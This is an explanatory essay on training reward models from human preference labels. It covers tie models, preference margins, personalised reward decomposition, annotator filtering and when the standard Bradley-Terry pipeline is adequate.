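The simplest way to use a tie is to count it as half a vote for each response, as Christiano and colleagues did. The Rao-Kupper model instead treats a tie as a difference too small to notice. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) compares these approaches with a third, which Roger Davidson proposed in 1970. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) gives Davidson's formula, in which the three outcomes have probabilities in the proportions

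A wins : B wins : tie = exp(r(A)) : exp(r(B)) : ν × exp([r(A) + r(B)] / 2)

In the Davidson model, a larger ν means more ties but doesn't change the odds of A winning against B winning, so the reward difference depends only on the decisive votes. If 50 people choose A, 20 choose B and 30 report a tie, the difference is ln(50/20), or 0.92. The Rao-Kupper model gives 0.69 for the same answers, and counting each tie as half a vote for each response gives 0.62. A developer who changes tie models should therefore retune beta.

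Collecting ties but ignoring them in training causes problems too. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains reward models for video, reports that the ordinary Bradley-Terry model often gives tied pairs sizeable reward differences. A loss that accounts for ties pulls these differences towards zero.

Margins use the strength of a preference in a similar way. Training subtracts a margin from the reward difference before comparing the prediction with the label, and the margin is larger for "much better" than for "slightly better". If people choose A 70% of the time and the margin is 1, the best-fitting reward difference rises from 0.85 to 1.85. Using margins this way makes sense only if "much better" means roughly the same to everyone.

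Tie models suit responses that seem about equally good. *Interpretable Feature Discovery* warns, in a different setting, that the lack of an answer can instead mean that something failed to attract attention. A developer could leave "can't say" answers out of the tie model and study them separately.

### Rewards for different people

A developer who believes that people want different things can fit a mixture of types, or predict a spread of rewards for each response, as Zhang and colleagues did. Many recent methods give each labeler their own reward, built from a few shared ones:

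Ann's reward = weight 1 × reward for brevity + weight 2 × reward for detail + …

The model learns the shared rewards from everyone and only the weights from Ann. The real components don't come with names like "brevity", and their meaning may be unclear.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) points out that a few labels can't determine these weights reliably. Its method estimates a range of plausible preferences for each person and makes more cautious predictions when a person's weight is spread over shared rewards that disagree. The paper reports higher accuracy than earlier methods on three benchmarks, including PRISM.

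Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, got a less encouraging result with human labels. They split each person's reward into a part that everyone shares and a personal part, so they could test the effect of removing the personal part. They studied 200 people from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs per person. The full model predicted about 67% of new choices correctly, compared with 64% for the reward model they started from. The whole gain came from the shared part. Adding the personal part changed accuracy by −0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19.

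More data per person didn't help, even for people with at least 250 pairs. For new users with only five labels, adding a personal part lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. The method showed no reliable benefit from personalization in PRISM either.

With simulated users, by contrast, a person's own reward predicted their choices 40 points better than another person's did. When the researchers planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore find strong differences of the kind it was designed to detect, but it could miss weaker ones or ones that the underlying model doesn't represent simply. Eldagla and colleagues also learned that a preprocessing bug had affected the published accuracy of an earlier personalised method. Developers should be wary of gains shown only on simulated users.

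A more modest approach is to personalise only the scale, as Raj did with human scores from PRISM. The method pulls a person's adjustment towards the average when that person has given few or erratic ratings. This cut the typical error by 8.6%, compared with 7.0% when each adjustment used only one person's data. However, personalising only the scale can't serve people who want different responses.

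### Should developers filter out inconsistency?

Some filters for careless annotators are easy to defend. Broukhim and colleagues showed each participant one coherent response and one that was clearly nonsense, and excluded people who preferred the nonsense. Five of the 53 people in the text group failed. Hardly anyone sincerely wants a nonsensical answer, so failing this check is good evidence of carelessness.

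Disagreement with other people is much weaker evidence. In the example from Shirali and colleagues, a filter that drops people who often oppose the majority would remove the 10% who find response A offensive.

Filtering out people who contradict themselves could have the opposite effect. Each member of the 90% majority has only a slight preference, so under the Bradley-Terry model they choose A 62% of the time and reverse 47% of their answers. The offended minority almost never reverse theirs. If many pairs were like this one, a self-consistency filter would remove most of the majority and leave mainly the minority. Two reasonable-sounding filters could therefore produce models with opposite preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering flipped 18.6% of harm verdicts, so such choices can matter with real ratings.

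Developers can also remove contested pairs. *PORT* describes a method that uses an existing reward model to score both responses in each pair and drops the pairs with similar scores. This removes some labeling mistakes, and the remaining labels will be cleaner if such mistakes are the main problem. But it also removes real ties and pairs on which two groups of similar size disagree, so the new reward model has fewer examples of responses that should get similar scores.

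Cho and colleagues argue for correcting labels instead, because a reversed label still contains useful information. That is true when an annotator chooses the wrong response by mistake. But if the 30 votes for B in a 70–30 split are sincere, reversing them would record 100 votes for A.

A project that filters its labels should keep the originals, so that it can train with and without the filter and check which prompts and labelers account for any change. It should also compare the filtered result with the result of removing the same number of labelers at random, because a smaller dataset can change verdicts by itself.

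### When is the standard pipeline good enough?

Collecting one forced choice per pair and fitting one Bradley-Terry reward is simple and covers more pairs on the same budget, since nine labels on one pair cost as much as one label on each of nine pairs. This approach usually ranks responses correctly when labels are inconsistent because of noise or because people with no preference split evenly.

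More elaborate methods often fail to beat ordinary DPO. In experiments by Cho and colleagues, label smoothing won only about 46% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, averaged over seven benchmarks, for each of three models trained on UltraFeedback. In a separate test on the same data without added noise, four of the six robust methods had average win rates of 50.2% or less. The human data studied by Eldagla and colleagues also support using a single shared reward, at least for predicting which response people will choose.

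A sensible default is therefore to train the standard model but record labeler IDs, offer a tie option and repeat a random subset of pairs. For a project with 100,000 labels at 26 cents each, 620 repeats would add about 0.6% to the labeling cost. If ties are common for some kind of prompt, the developer can use a tie model for those prompts. If reversals on repeated pairs are common but lasting differences between people are small, more labels or clearer instructions are more useful than personal rewards.

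If people differ consistently on some prompts, the developer can test whether separate rewards predict those people's new choices better than a shared reward does. But predicting choices isn't enough. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that trained reward models reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings of personalised responses, and suggests that the user should ideally be the judge. For a choice such as whether an answer should be brief or detailed, the model could ask the user.
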